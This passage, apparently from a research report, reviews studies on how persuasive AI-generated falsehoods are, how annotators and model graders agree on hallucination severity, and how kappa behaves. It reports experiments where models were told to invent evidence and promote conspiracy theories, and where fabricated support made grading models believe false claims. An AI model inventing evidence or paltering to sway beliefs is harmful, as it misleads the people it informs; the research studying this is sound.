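Hackenburg and colleagues found little evidence that the false claims were what persuaded people. After they controlled for the total number of claims, conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. When they told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use made-up information, it was 0.73 points less persuasive than under the ordinary instruction to use facts, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

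That last test was weak, however, because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The estimate of 0.30 points per claim also does not isolate the effect of one more fact, because the researchers randomly assigned strategies rather than numbers of claims, and a strategy changes much else about a conversation. Participants also rated political positions, such as whether a policy is a good idea, rather than whether a particular statement was true.

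*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) measured belief in conspiracy theories, most of them false, in four experiments with 3,996 Americans in total. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that argued either for or against it, and then rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

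Those experiments all used GPT-4o:

| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

In the first two experiments, GPT-4o was about as good at promoting a theory as at refuting it. One participant's confidence that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after a conversation in which the standard model supplied invented evidence.

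Instructing the model to be accurate cut the effect of promoting a conspiracy theory by roughly two-thirds and left refutation about as strong as before. Part of the drop came from the 14.8% of promotion conversations in which the model argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by an average of 14.4 points. When the model did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of the standard model's effect, even with most of the falsehoods removed.

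The fourth experiment, with 1,272 participants, used four newer models. The researchers gave all of them permission to invent evidence:

| Model | Change in belief when told to argue for the theory | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions. Among the other three models, the one with the smallest share of false claims raised belief most, and the one with the largest share raised it least. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results count against the idea that more false claims always make a model more persuasive. In the first two experiments, even the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting the theories raised belief by 10.7 and 11.5 points, respectively. The model could select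 suggestive facts and leave out their context, which is the paltering that Liang and colleagues describe.

Neither study isolates the effect of a single device, because a whole conversation contains many. The effects may also differ in size in a summary or a report, since a conversation in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

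The effects on belief could also be reversed, at least immediately. In the experiment without safeguards, a second conversation corrected the false claims, and belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. The participant who had been 99% confident about chemtrails ended at 10%. Belief also did not translate directly into action, so measuring belief can't replace measuring consequences. In the fourth experiment, Claude and Grok each raised the share of people who said they would post in favour of the theory by less than 9 percentage points, and neither increase was statistically significant.

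### When misleading advice seems to help

Not every study finds that misleading text deceives readers. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) asked 98 people to judge 40 claims as true or false. For each claim, participants gave a first answer and could then ask for advice, which came in one of eight styles. Some styles were helpful, such as a step-by-step explanation, while others were meant to confuse, distort the evidence or arouse distrust.

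Accuracy rose from 56.1% before advice to 72.3% afterwards, and three of the misleading styles contributed to the gain. Accuracy rose by 17.7 percentage points with advice containing deliberate absurdities and by 13.2 points with advice that distorted or left out key information. The improvement with advice designed to mislead was also statistically significant.

One possible reason is that people noticed something wrong and examined the claim more carefully. One participant recalled advice about a baseball player who had supposedly played underwater ping pong, a claim people can distrust without expert knowledge. Participants also learned after every answer whether they had been right, so they could discover which advisers were unreliable.

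The advice could also contain the right answer. For a claim that noble gases are odourless and react very little, the absurd version called them "generous gases" of "high-class stature", but it still listed the properties in the claim. A participant who ignored the nonsense could use those properties to answer correctly, in which case the accurate part of the advice improved the answer and the fabricated part did not help.

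Response bias is a simpler explanation, as Sabouri and colleagues acknowledge. Of the 40 claims, 26 were false, so a person who answered "false" every time would score 65%, compared with the 56.1% that participants scored at first. Anything that made people more suspicious would raise their scores, even if they became no better at telling true claims from false ones. Separate results for true and false claims would show whether this happened, but the paper does not report them.

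The design makes the problem worse, because each style had its own five claims. If four of the five claims paired with a style were false, a participant who distrusted every claim would score 80% for that style. One unusually easy claim would also raise accuracy, since it makes up a fifth of the evidence for its style. The researchers also did not check whether participants noticed the distortions, so the idea that people examined the claims more carefully is untested. They call the study exploratory, and it is too weak to show that misleading text is harmless. It does suggest that a fabrication can be too absurd to mislead readers, and counting devices with the codebook would not reveal this.

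### Why simulated readers are weaker evidence

Testing every device on many claims takes a lot of participants, and having a language model play the readers is much cheaper. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses both human participants and a language model, so the two can be compared.

The researchers first mapped the persuasion strategies in 214,646 claims that fact-checkers had examined. Appeals to authority and to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims, but how often a strategy appears doesn't show whether it works. They then wrote a briefing about the strategies, with a reminder that a persuasive claim is not necessarily false, and tested whether it improved discernment.

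The simulated readers were copies of GPT-4o-mini, each told to answer as a particular American adult whose profile came from real survey answers. The human readers were 749 American adults. Both groups rated claims from 1 to 7, and the measure was the gap between the average rating for true claims and the average for false ones.

| Readers | Increase in the gap after the briefing |
|---|---|
| Simulated | 1.29 |
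| People, all claims | 0.23 (not significant) |
| People, unfamiliar claims only | 0.42 |

The briefing's effect was more than five times as large in simulated readers as in people, so testing only simulated readers would have greatly overestimated the benefit. The briefing helped both groups, especially with claims the reader knew little about. People became slightly better at ranking true claims above false ones, from 76% of pairs to 80%, and did not become more doubtful of true claims.

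The comparison matters because Guo and colleagues used only simulated readers to test whether persuasion strategies make a falsehood more believable, which is the question closest to this section's. They had a model write 2,000 false claims, some with no guidance and some with information about which strategies are common and which tend to appear together. Average believability rose from 2.68 without guidance to 2.94 with it. False claims that had really circulated about the same events scored 3.13.

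A rise of 0.26 points in simulated readers' belief ratings might be much smaller in people, or absent. The experiment also varied the mixture of strategies across newly written claims instead of holding the claim fixed, so it can't show what any single strategy contributed. Simulated readers are useful for choosing which wordings to test on people, but their ratings should not decide how much weight a device gets in a grading scheme.

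### Invented anecdotes

None of these experiments tested an invented anecdote on its own, so they do not show how far the weeping teacher in output (d) would raise belief. The nearest evidence comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who in one strategy told the model to share personal experiences and build compelling narratives. Their best strategy, telling the model to use facts, was 2.29 points more persuasive than the basic instruction. The second-best was 1.37 points more persuasive, so the storytelling strategy had an advantage of at most 1.37 points.

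This suggests that stories are not the most powerful tool in a political conversation, but it is weak evidence about the effect of a single invented scene. Models given other instructions could also have told stories, and models told to tell stories could also have cited facts. The comparison also does not separate invented stories from real ones, since a model could make up a personal experience or retell a real person's.

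It is also hard to decide what an anecdote is supposed to make people believe. Someone may accept that a retired teacher wept at the council meeting and still not believe that the council closed the library to save money. Political opinion is even further removed from the anecdote, since the same person may think the closure was right. An experiment that measured only opinion could show no effect even if every participant believed the story about the teacher.

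A direct test would use three passages of equal length, all falsely claiming that the council closed the library to save money. One would add the anecdote about a retired teacher weeping at the meeting, another an invented statistic, and the third neutral filler. Participants would then rate how strongly they believed that the council closed the library to save money and that the teacher wept. The experiment would need many such sets of passages, including sets with true claims and real anecdotes.

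If people believed in the teacher but not in the financial motive, the anecdote would be a believable fabrication but a poor credibility device. It would be effective as both only if they came to believe in the motive as well. Without such results, annotators can record that an anecdote is present, but they have no data to justify scoring it as more believable than a precise number or a cited source.

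## Getting human annotators to agree on severity

Two annotators should usually give the same falsehood the same severity grade. If they don't, a difference between two models' severity scores may reflect only who graded which model. Agreement doesn't prove that the scale measures the right thing, because annotators can make the same mistake.

### From draft rules to final labels

The work has seven steps:

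1. Draft a definition of each level, with examples that fall close to the line between levels.
2. Pilot the rules by having at least two annotators grade a small set of errors.
3. Revise the rules wherever the annotators read them differently, and pilot them again on new errors.
4. Have the annotators label the real set independently, without seeing one another's grades.
5. Measure agreement before anyone discusses a case.
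6. Settle the disputes by a method chosen in advance.
7. Report both the raw labels and the settled ones.

The borderline examples matter most in the first step. Suppose "major" means that a reader could lose money or a legal right, and residents have 21 days after the vote on the library closure to object. If the vote was on 4 March, a summary that dates it 5 March could make a resident miss the deadline, while one that dates it 3 March only makes residents hurry. An annotator who has only the definition might call both errors minor because each is off by one day. With an example of each, the annotator knows to check whether the error makes the deadline seem later or earlier than it is.

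Pilot studies can expose instructions that are clear only to the person who wrote them. In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, 2026), 31 Flemish clinicians checked 30 summaries of hospital discharge letters against the instructions given to GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed least about medication, partly because they interpreted phrases such as "show temporary medication" differently. Some of their disagreements were about summaries with nothing wrong in them.

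Few researchers report all of these steps. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 64 human evaluations of hallucinations from 2019 to 2024, published at leading conferences and in journals on language processing. Only 22 described any quality checks, and only seven mentioned a pilot. Forty-six came with guidelines, but only six gave examples. Five did not define hallucination.

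According to the survey's text, 27 evaluations gave no figure for agreement, although one of its charts shows 20. Agreement was high in 20 of the other 37, medium in 15 and low in only two. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that researchers with low figures tend to leave them out, perhaps for fear that reviewers will reject the paper. If so, published agreement is higher than annotators usually achieve. The survey has no agreement figure of its own, because one researcher read each paper and two team members rechecked the entries later.

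### How kappa works

Suppose annotators A and B grade 100 errors as minor or major:

| | B says minor | B says major | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says minor | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| A says major | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

They agree on 85 errors, but they would agree on many even if they handed out the same numbers of grades at random. Both would say "minor" for 0.88 × 0.87 = 0.7656 of the errors and "major" for 0.12 × 0.13 = 0.0156, which makes 0.7812 in total. Kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement they covered:

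κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.85 − 0.7812) / (1 − 0.7812) = 0.31

Now suppose major errors are common. The annotators agree on 43 minor errors and 42 major ones, and disagree on the other 15, split 8 and 7 as before. Agreement is still 85%, but chance agreement falls to 50%, and kappa is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70.

### Why rare severe errors need separate attention

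For a severity scale, the lower kappa of 0.31 is a fair warning, although some people treat the drop from 0.70 as a quirk of the formula, which statisticians call the prevalence paradox. In the case where kappa was 0.31, at least one annotator called 20 errors major, and they agreed on only five of those. Where it was 0.70, they agreed on 42 out of 57. If A had labelled every error in the 0.31 case minor without reading any of them, A would have agreed with B 87% of the time, more than the 85% A achieved by reading, but kappa would have been zero.

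Kappa is also unstable when one label is rare. If the annotators had agreed that two of the 15 disputed errors were major (one from each side of the split), kappa would have risen from 0.31 to 0.44 in the first case, but only from 0.70 to 0.74 in the second. A report on severity should therefore include the full table of counts and state how often the annotators agreed on the severe errors. Researchers can also pick extra severe errors for double labelling, but the resulting kappa describes that selected set rather than the natural mix of errors.

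Deschepper's clinicians show the same gap between percentage agreement and kappa. On a typical question about content, 84% of them gave the same answer. Across all the questions, including many easy ones about layout, the median kappa between pairs of clinicians was 0.36. The intraclass correlation was 0.945, because it rises when the questions differ a lot from one another. Anyone who chose the statistic after seeing the results could have reported the clinicians' agreement as excellent or mediocre.

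Deschepper also reports a prevalence index, which is 0 when two answers are equally common and 1 when everyone always gives the same answer. It was 0.77 for the layout questions and 0.55 for the content questions. For the two cases above it would be 0.75 and 0.01, so a reader can see why their kappas differ.

The effect also occurs when errors are the common label. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026), pairs of medical experts reviewed 114 passages already flagged as suspicious. Both experts found an error in 90 passages, neither did in two, and they split on 22. They agreed on 81% of the passages, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.05. With so few error-free passages, the experts had little chance to show that they could distinguish them from passages with errors.

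### Weighted kappa for ordered levels

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement alike. On a scale of minor, moderate and major, a split between minor and major is worse than a split between minor and moderate, and weighted kappa takes this into account:

weighted κ = 1 − (weighted disagreement observed / weighted disagreement expected by chance)

A two-level disagreement counts twice as much as a one-level disagreement with linear weights and four times as much with squared weights.

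Suppose two pairs of annotators each grade 100 errors. The annotators in each pair agree on 50 minor, 20 moderate and 10 major errors. The first pair's 20 disagreements are all one level apart, half between minor and moderate and half between moderate and major. The second pair's 20 disagreements are all between minor and major. No annotator is consistently harsher than their partner.

| Disagreements | Ordinary kappa | Linear weights | Squared weights |
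|---|---|---|---|
| All one level apart | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| All two levels apart | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

Ordinary kappa barely separates the two pairs, although the second pair is much less reliable. But the choice of weights can change the first pair's score from 0.73 to 0.81 even though their labels stay the same, so researchers should fix the weights beforehand and report ordinary kappa as well. Linear weights also assume that the levels are evenly spaced, and nothing supports that assumption for the six grades of invention, which are only ranks. Weighted kappa makes no sense for types of error, because types have no order. With only two levels, it equals ordinary kappa.

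### What finer grades cost

More levels give annotators more lines to disagree about. An early example comes from Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, who had GPT-3 write 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia and labelled all 1,908 sentences:

| Label | Definition | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | The information is correct | 27.0% |
| Minor inaccurate | Some of the information is false, but the sentence is related to the topic | 33.1% |
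| Major inaccurate | The sentence is entirely hallucinated and unrelated to the topic | 39.9% |

These labels measure how much of a sentence is invented, not how much harm it could do, so a wrong drug dose would be only a minor inaccuracy. They also don't cover a sentence that is entirely invented but still on topic, as with the weeping teacher.

Two annotators labelled 201 of the sentences. Their kappa was 0.595 for the three labels, and 0.748 after the researchers merged the two kinds of inaccuracy. If those sentences had the same mix of labels as the whole collection, the annotators agreed on about 73% of them with three labels and 90% with two. More than 60% of their disagreements would then be about how inaccurate a sentence was, and the rest about whether it was inaccurate at all.

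The third label is still worth the lower kappa if an editor would treat major and minor errors differently.

### Agreeing on which errors exist

Annotators can't agree on the severity of an error that only one of them has noticed. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, where seven physicians marked hallucinations in models' answers on 20 published hospital cases and gave each hallucination a type and a risk level from 0 (no risk) to 5 (catastrophic). The physicians worked from written definitions and examples, and could ask a researcher when in doubt.

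Average agreement between pairs of physicians was 0.272 on type and 0.347 on risk. Both figures come from a variant of the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels two people share by the number of labels either of them used. Unlike kappa, it does not correct for chance. If two physicians each recorded four labels and shared two, they would score 2/6, or 0.33. This agreement is too low to trust one physician's labels for any single text, although Kim and colleagues call it moderate.

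In one example of the problem, three physicians each found a different fault in GPT-4o's timeline of a case. The first objected that it left out a gastric bypass operation from six years earlier, which was crucial to the diagnosis. The second said the content was accurate but the timeline ignored two visits to the doctor. The third found that it put findings from the clinic and the emergency department at the wrong times. The physicians were grading three different things, and leaving out the operation is an omission, which many definitions of hallucination exclude.

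Even annotators who notice the same error may mark different words. *SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) describes Mu-SHROOM, a collection of model answers in 14 languages. Annotators highlighted the fewest characters that would have to be changed or deleted to make an answer correct. To measure agreement, the researchers calculated the share of annotators who had marked each character, then averaged those shares over all the characters that at least one annotator had marked. If two annotators checked the altered library vote and one marked "7 to 2" while the other marked "voted 7 to 2", they would score 0.75 despite agreeing completely about the error.

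On the test questions, agreement scores ranged from 0.485 for English to 0.873 for Italian. These scores aren't directly comparable, because most languages had three annotators for each answer while English had about 11. The calculation includes only characters that at least one annotator marked, so the lowest possible score is 1/3 with three annotators and 1/11 with 11. When Vázquez and colleagues recalculated the English, Spanish and Chinese scores with fewer annotators, agreement rose, but the number of annotators did not explain all of the gap.

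In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) re-examined the English annotations. In 22.3% of the pairs that differed, both annotators had marked the same number of passages, and one person's marks lay inside the other's. These are mostly disputes about where an error begins and ends. Agreement between each annotator and the majority of the others is also much lower when boundaries have to match exactly (0.29) than when overlapping characters count (0.65).

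### Rewriting instead of marking

Asking annotators to correct the text may work better than asking them to highlight it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, gave 150 Chinese answers from Mu-SHROOM to 40 people, who rewrote them to be factually correct while the software recorded every change. Four people rewrote each answer. The researchers counted whatever a person deleted as a hallucination:

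| Share of annotators who had to agree | Tokens per answer, marking | Tokens per answer, rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 195 | 269 |
| 75% | 87 | 226 |
| 100% | 30 | 157 |

The rewriters also agreed more about individual tokens, with an average simple agreement (not kappa) of 0.756, against 0.462 for the original markers. One likely reason is that a person who has to write a correct sentence can't skim past a wrong date.

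However, the comparison didn't isolate the effect of the method. Different people did the marking and the rewriting, and the markers could consult only Wikipedia, while the rewriters could use either Google or GPT-4o. Also, up to six people marked each answer, and six people agree unanimously less often than four.

More deleted text also doesn't always mean more errors. One answer wrongly named *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* as David Sandberg's first film and added that it had won the Palme d'Or. A participant changed the film to *Lights Out* and deleted the sentence about the prize, although *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* did win it. The amount of deleted text is therefore only a rough measure of how much of an answer is invented, and it doesn't measure how serious the consequences are.

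Rewriting is still a good way to build the list of errors. Annotators can correct the text, compare their corrections to agree on a common list, and then grade each item independently. A kappa calculated on that list measures only agreement about severity. Liu and colleagues also found that people from outside computer science, mostly from the humanities, deleted about a quarter more text than computer scientists did. Many of the questions were about history or art, so knowing the subject may have helped more than knowing the technology.

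### Errors that the first annotators miss

A common list of errors leaves out any that the search missed. Cecil and Freedman studied 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections, including 140 in which they had told the model to insert an error. Medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers first read the answers section by section. Of the 1,741 sections that contained a claim, the annotators unanimously found an error in only six.

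The researchers then used GPT-5 to look for more possible errors, and sent 834 sections to adjudicators, who decide disputed cases. Nearly half of the sections were included because the first annotators disagreed, and nearly half because only GPT-5 had flagged them. Medical experts judged each section from their training, while professional fact-checkers searched for published evidence. The experts found errors in 83% of the sections and the fact-checkers in 71%.

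An individual first annotator had caught only about 20% of the errors, measured against those decisions. Many of the missed errors were serious. The experts called the error major in 35% of their initial judgements. The first annotators' most common overall rating for short answers with an error in every section was "fully accurate". Grading a whole answer by impression is therefore a poor substitute for grading each error.

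The 20% may be somewhat unfair to the first annotators. Their instructions told them not to verify references, but the adjudicators could count a false reference as an error, and some also counted missing information. On the other hand, the adjudicators never saw sections that neither the annotators nor GPT-5 had flagged, so the total leaves out errors that everyone missed.

Cecil and Freedman found the same problem when they applied the same method to MedExpert, an existing set of medical answers labelled by experts. GPT-5 flagged 65 sections that the original annotators had passed, and adjudicators found errors in 51 of them. Some of these errors, such as how to classify cheeses that a pregnant woman can eat, may fall outside the scope of MedExpert, which focuses on clinical harm. But another error, about how much bleeding is normal after amniocentesis (a test of the fluid around the foetus),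 could do real harm.

Missed errors can distort the mix of severity grades as well as the error count. If annotators notice invented scenes more often than wrong doses, a model that makes both kinds of error will look more prone to invention and less dangerous than it is.

### Settling disputes

The rule for settling disagreements can change the results as much as the annotators do. Manakul and colleagues gave each disputed sentence the worse of its two labels. In the first kappa example, that rule would produce 20 major errors, although A found 12 and B found 13. Requiring both annotators to agree would produce five. Manakul and colleagues' rule applied only to the 201 sentences with two annotators, so the other 1,707 had one chance to receive a harsh label instead of two.

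Taking the more severe label makes sense for screening, where missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. It works poorly for comparing models, because careless annotation then makes fabrications look more severe than they are. A third person can decide instead, as the senior clinician did for Asgari and colleagues, but may side with whichever annotator argued better.

Cecil and Freedman's procedure shows this influence because their medical experts judged each section both before and after reading the comments from the annotators and GPT-5. In 8% of cases, an expert moved from "no error" to an error, usually a minor one. The labels don't show whether the comments pointed out real mistakes or merely sounded convincing.

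Publishing the raw labels lets other people apply a different rule. Someone who thinks taking the worse label exaggerates severity can count five major errors instead of 20, or leave out the 15 disputed errors and check whether two models still rank in the same order.

### When disagreement is worth keeping

Some disagreement is noise, as when an annotator gets tired, misses a word or clicks the wrong button. One check is to show annotators some of the same errors again a week later, without their earlier grades. If annotator A departs from their own earlier grades about as often as from annotator B's, the disagreement between A and B is probably just noise. Noise also tends to be spread across many kinds of error, while an ambiguous rule produces disputes about one kind, as the medication instructions did in Ghent.

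Annotators may also disagree because they have different readers or stakes in mind. One may grade the altered library vote "none" for a casual reader, while another grades it "major" for a lawyer. Neither is careless, but averaging their grades would give something like "moderate", which is wrong for both readers. It is better to name the reader in the rules, or to collect a separate grade for each reader and calculate kappa within each set.

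It can be hard to tell afterwards whether a disagreement was a slip or a real difference of opinion. Cecil and Freedman's medical experts and fact-checkers agreed on 73% of judgements. The experts alone saw an error in 18%, and the fact-checkers alone in 9%. Clinical experience might explain the experts' extra errors, since a statement can match a published source and still mislead a particular patient. But the experts may also have been readier to accept other people's comments. The study can't separate slips from real differences, a limitation noted in the paper. Asking annotators to write down which reader they had in mind, and what that reader might do, would make it much easier to tell them apart.

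Vázquez and colleagues kept the disagreement in their data. They recorded the share of annotators who marked each character as well as a majority label, because a single correct answer may be too simple. A severity study could do the same by reporting, for example, that seven of ten annotators called an error major. The other three may have been careless or thinking of a different reader, so the study should also report annotators' reasons. An editor deciding whether to publish or block the text can't act on a share, and should use the grade for the reader the error could harm most.

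## Using a language model to grade severity

Human annotation is slow and expensive, so many researchers instead use a *model grader*, a language model that assigns severity grades. *Large Language Models as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of marking the errors in 1,000 short texts at about $500 for crowdworkers and $3.60 for OpenAI's o3-mini. The saving is useful only if the model's labels mean the same thing as a competent person's.

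### Setting up the grader

A grader's prompt should contain the severity rubric, the text, the evidence for judging it and, if grades depend on consequences, a description of the reader. A model given only output (a) can't determine that the real library vote was 6 to 3. With the source sentence, it can detect the alteration, but it will probably still grade the error as harmless unless the prompt also describes the lawyer and the two-thirds rule.

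Detailed guidelines help a model's marks match human ones. Kasner and colleagues compared two models' marks with their own on 84 texts, scoring the overlap from 0 to 1. Removing the detailed guidelines lowered Llama 3.3's score from 0.16 to 0.09 and DeepSeek-R1's from 0.23 to 0.19. Adding five worked examples to the guidelines raised Llama's score to 0.23 but lowered DeepSeek's to 0.20, so it is worth testing examples on each grader before relying on them.

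Asking the grading model narrow questions is safer than asking broad ones. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) checks whether the sources cited by AI research agents support the agents' claims. It gives its grader the retrieved source and asks about specific facts instead of overall quality.

A model may grade the same error differently each time, so researchers often run the grader several times and take the majority grade. Each run should start in a new context, without the earlier scores. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that a grader that sees those scores no longer judges independently.

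The last step is to compare the grades with human labels, and it matters who provides them. Kasner and colleagues examined samples of annotations by hand and found that 49.5% of the models' annotations and 45.3% of the crowdworkers' were completely correct. A grader that disagrees with crowdworkers may therefore be right, so they recommend checking it against labels from experts.

### Consistency and validity

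A grader is *consistent* if it gives the same error the same grade each time. It is *valid* if its grades match those of competent people or the actual effects on readers. If five runs all grade the altered library vote as harmless, they are consistent but all wrong for the lawyer. Taking the majority grade across runs removes random mistakes but keeps any that the runs share.

*HALAS* reports how consistently a language model graded severity, but it reports no human check of the grades. Human annotators first marked the hallucinations that seven speech-to-text systems produced from recordings of companies' earnings calls. GPT-4o mini then graded each hallucination five times as minor, moderate or severe, according to how far it changed the meaning. Kappa for agreement among these five runs was above 0.79. The paper also gives a kappa of 0.87 for agreement between human annotators on where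 the hallucinations were.

| Speech-to-text systems | Share of hallucinations graded severe |
|---|---|
| Parakeet-TDT v2, CrisperWhisper, Whisper large v3 | More than 25% each |
| Canary-1B, Canary-1B-Flash, Whisper large v2 | More than 38% each |

The text gives only these lower limits and does not place the seventh system, Whisper large v3 Turbo, in either group. For the first three systems, most hallucinations were minor. The moderate grade was the rarest for every system. Without human grades, it is unclear whether this is because the systems produce mostly harmless filler and serious distortions or because GPT-4o mini avoids the middle of the scale.

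A separate test in *HALAS* gives some reason to doubt the severity grades. GPT-4o mini had to identify which Whisper large v3 transcripts contained hallucinations by comparing them with the correct text. It caught 63% of those transcripts, but only 30% of the transcripts it flagged contained a hallucination. It was right 72% of the time, while the published figures imply that flagging nothing would have been right about 85% of the time. Grading a hallucination that a person has already marked is a different task and may be easier, so this result does not show that the severity grades are wrong.

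### Comparisons with clinicians

Two studies of mental-health chatbots compared model graders with experts. Both covered harmful replies of any kind, such as those that failed to mention a crisis line, so their results apply to grading replies by their consequences but only partly to grading falsehoods.

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, used 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, most of whom were at some risk of suicide. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five aspects of safety, choosing between best practice, suboptimal with low potential for harm, high potential for harm, and not relevant. Four models used the same rubric. The figures for agreement are Krippendorff's alphas:

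| Grader | With itself, over five runs | With the clinicians' majority rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.92 | 0.77 |

Each grader's agreement with itself was at least 0.15 higher than its agreement with the clinicians. These are still good results, because the clinicians' agreement with one another was only 0.77.

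The models were weaker graders on the most serious cases. Of the ratings where most clinicians saw high potential for harm, the models caught between 77.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 84.9% (GPT-5.2), although Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall agreement with the clinicians and GPT-5.2 nearly the lowest. Someone screening for dangerous replies might still prefer GPT-5.2, depending on how many false alarms it raises. All the researchers and clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test, so an outside replication would be useful.

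The second study, *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. It used GPT-4o mini to grade the replies of AI counsellors from 1 to 5 and counted any grade of 2 or more as harmful. Two experts labelled 100 samples as harmful or not harmful. GPT-4o mini's labels matched one expert's 86.8% of the time, the other's 80.0% of the time, and 77.9% of the time when the experts agreed. The kappas were low, at 0.327, 0.387 and 0.342 respectively.

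The published percentages are enough to work out the counts for each expert, leaving out cases the expert called neutral:

| | Expert said harmful | Grader agreed | Expert said not harmful | Grader agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 82 | 75 | 9 | 4 |
| Expert B | 67 | 63 | 23 | 9 |

GPT-4o mini rarely missed a harmful reply, but it labeled more than half of the harmless ones harmful. It agreed with expert A on 79 of 91 replies, whereas labeling every reply harmful would have agreed on 82. Lee and colleagues describe the alignment as strong, but these counts don't support that. The experts didn't use the 1-to-5 scale, so the comparison doesn't test whether the grader can distinguish a 2 from a 4.

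Lee and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite regrade nearly 3,000 replies to see whether GPT-4o mini, the original grader, treated OpenAI's models differently. They found no sign that it did, but the two graders agreed on whether a reply was harmful in only about 53% of cases. Because the harm rate depends so much on the choice of grader, any report of it should name the grader.

### When the grade includes confidence

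*Tone Matters* used GPT-4o mini to grade answers to questions about 600 synthetic images, without giving it the images. Each image lacks the detail that the question asks about, such as a readable name on a badge. The grader's prompt contained the question, the answer and a statement that the detail was missing, so the grader could treat any specific answer as invented.

| Grade | What the answer does |
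|---|---|
| 1 | Refuses to give the detail |
| 2 | Describes the object or scene without giving the detail |
| 3 | Makes a partial, vague or hedged guess |
| 4 | Confidently gives one specific detail |
| 5 | Gives an elaborate or structured fabrication |

One model answered that an unreadable watch "seems to read approximately 3:13". When prompted more forcefully, it answered that the time was 3:13. The first answer scores a 3 on the rubric and the second a 4, although the invented time is the same. The severity score therefore partly measures how credible the wording makes a fabrication sound.

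This is a flaw if the grade is supposed to show how much a model invented or what harm could follow. A hedged guess at a drug dose would get a 3, and a confident error about the colour of the box a 4. But the scale suits *Tone Matters*, which studies whether pushier prompts make a model state an invented answer more firmly. It could also suit a study of how readily people rely on an answer. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people relied too heavily on answers with words that strengthen a claim in every language it tested.

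A grader can also score confidence separately. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) has a grader score only how decisive the wording is, from 0 for hesitant to 1 for leaving no room for doubt. With that score alongside a severity grade, a reader could see that the two answers about the watch differ in confidence but not in content.

Average grades on the *Tone Matters* scale can be misleading because grades 1 and 2 are for answers that are not hallucinations. A model that refuses half the time and produces elaborate fabrications the other half averages 3, as does a model that always makes a hedged guess. People separately labelled whether each answer was a hallucination, so averaging the grades of only the answers they labelled as hallucinations would avoid the problem.

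Hiding the image also prevents the grader from catching some inventions. It can detect that a name on the badge is invented, but it cannot check an added claim that the badge is lying on a wooden desk. It can therefore give a 1 or 2 to an answer that invents something other than the missing detail.

### Whether credibility devices sway the grader

Devices that make a fabrication more believable, such as an invented source or confident wording, could distort its severity grade. The grade will be too low if an invented source leads the model to classify a false claim as true, and too high if the model treats confident wording as a sign of severity.

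There is strong evidence that invented support can convince models. *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven model set-ups, including GPT-5. GPT-4.1 wrote false claims based on real news articles and made up evidence for them, such as expert statements and leaked reports. It then criticised and rewrote the evidence until obvious contradictions were gone. The tested models rated their belief in each claim from 1 to 5, and the finished evidence raised their ratings by an average of 93%.

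The rise in ratings is substantial in points as well as in percentages, which look large on a scale that starts at 1. For the subtlest claims, GPT-5's average rating was 1.94 without evidence and 3.91 with the finished evidence. With first drafts of the evidence, the rating fell to 1.72. When GPT-4.1 added a warning about the intent behind the finished evidence, the rating dropped to 2.81.

Reasoning did not keep the models from being misled by invented support. Qwen-turbo's average rating for the same claims was 4.05 with its reasoning mode on and 3.36 with it off. By contrast, Kasner and colleagues found that reasoning models made better annotators, most clearly when they had source data to check. The models in *The Facade of Truth* had only the claim and its invented support. A grader with the real source should be harder to fool, though *The Facade of Truth* did not test this.

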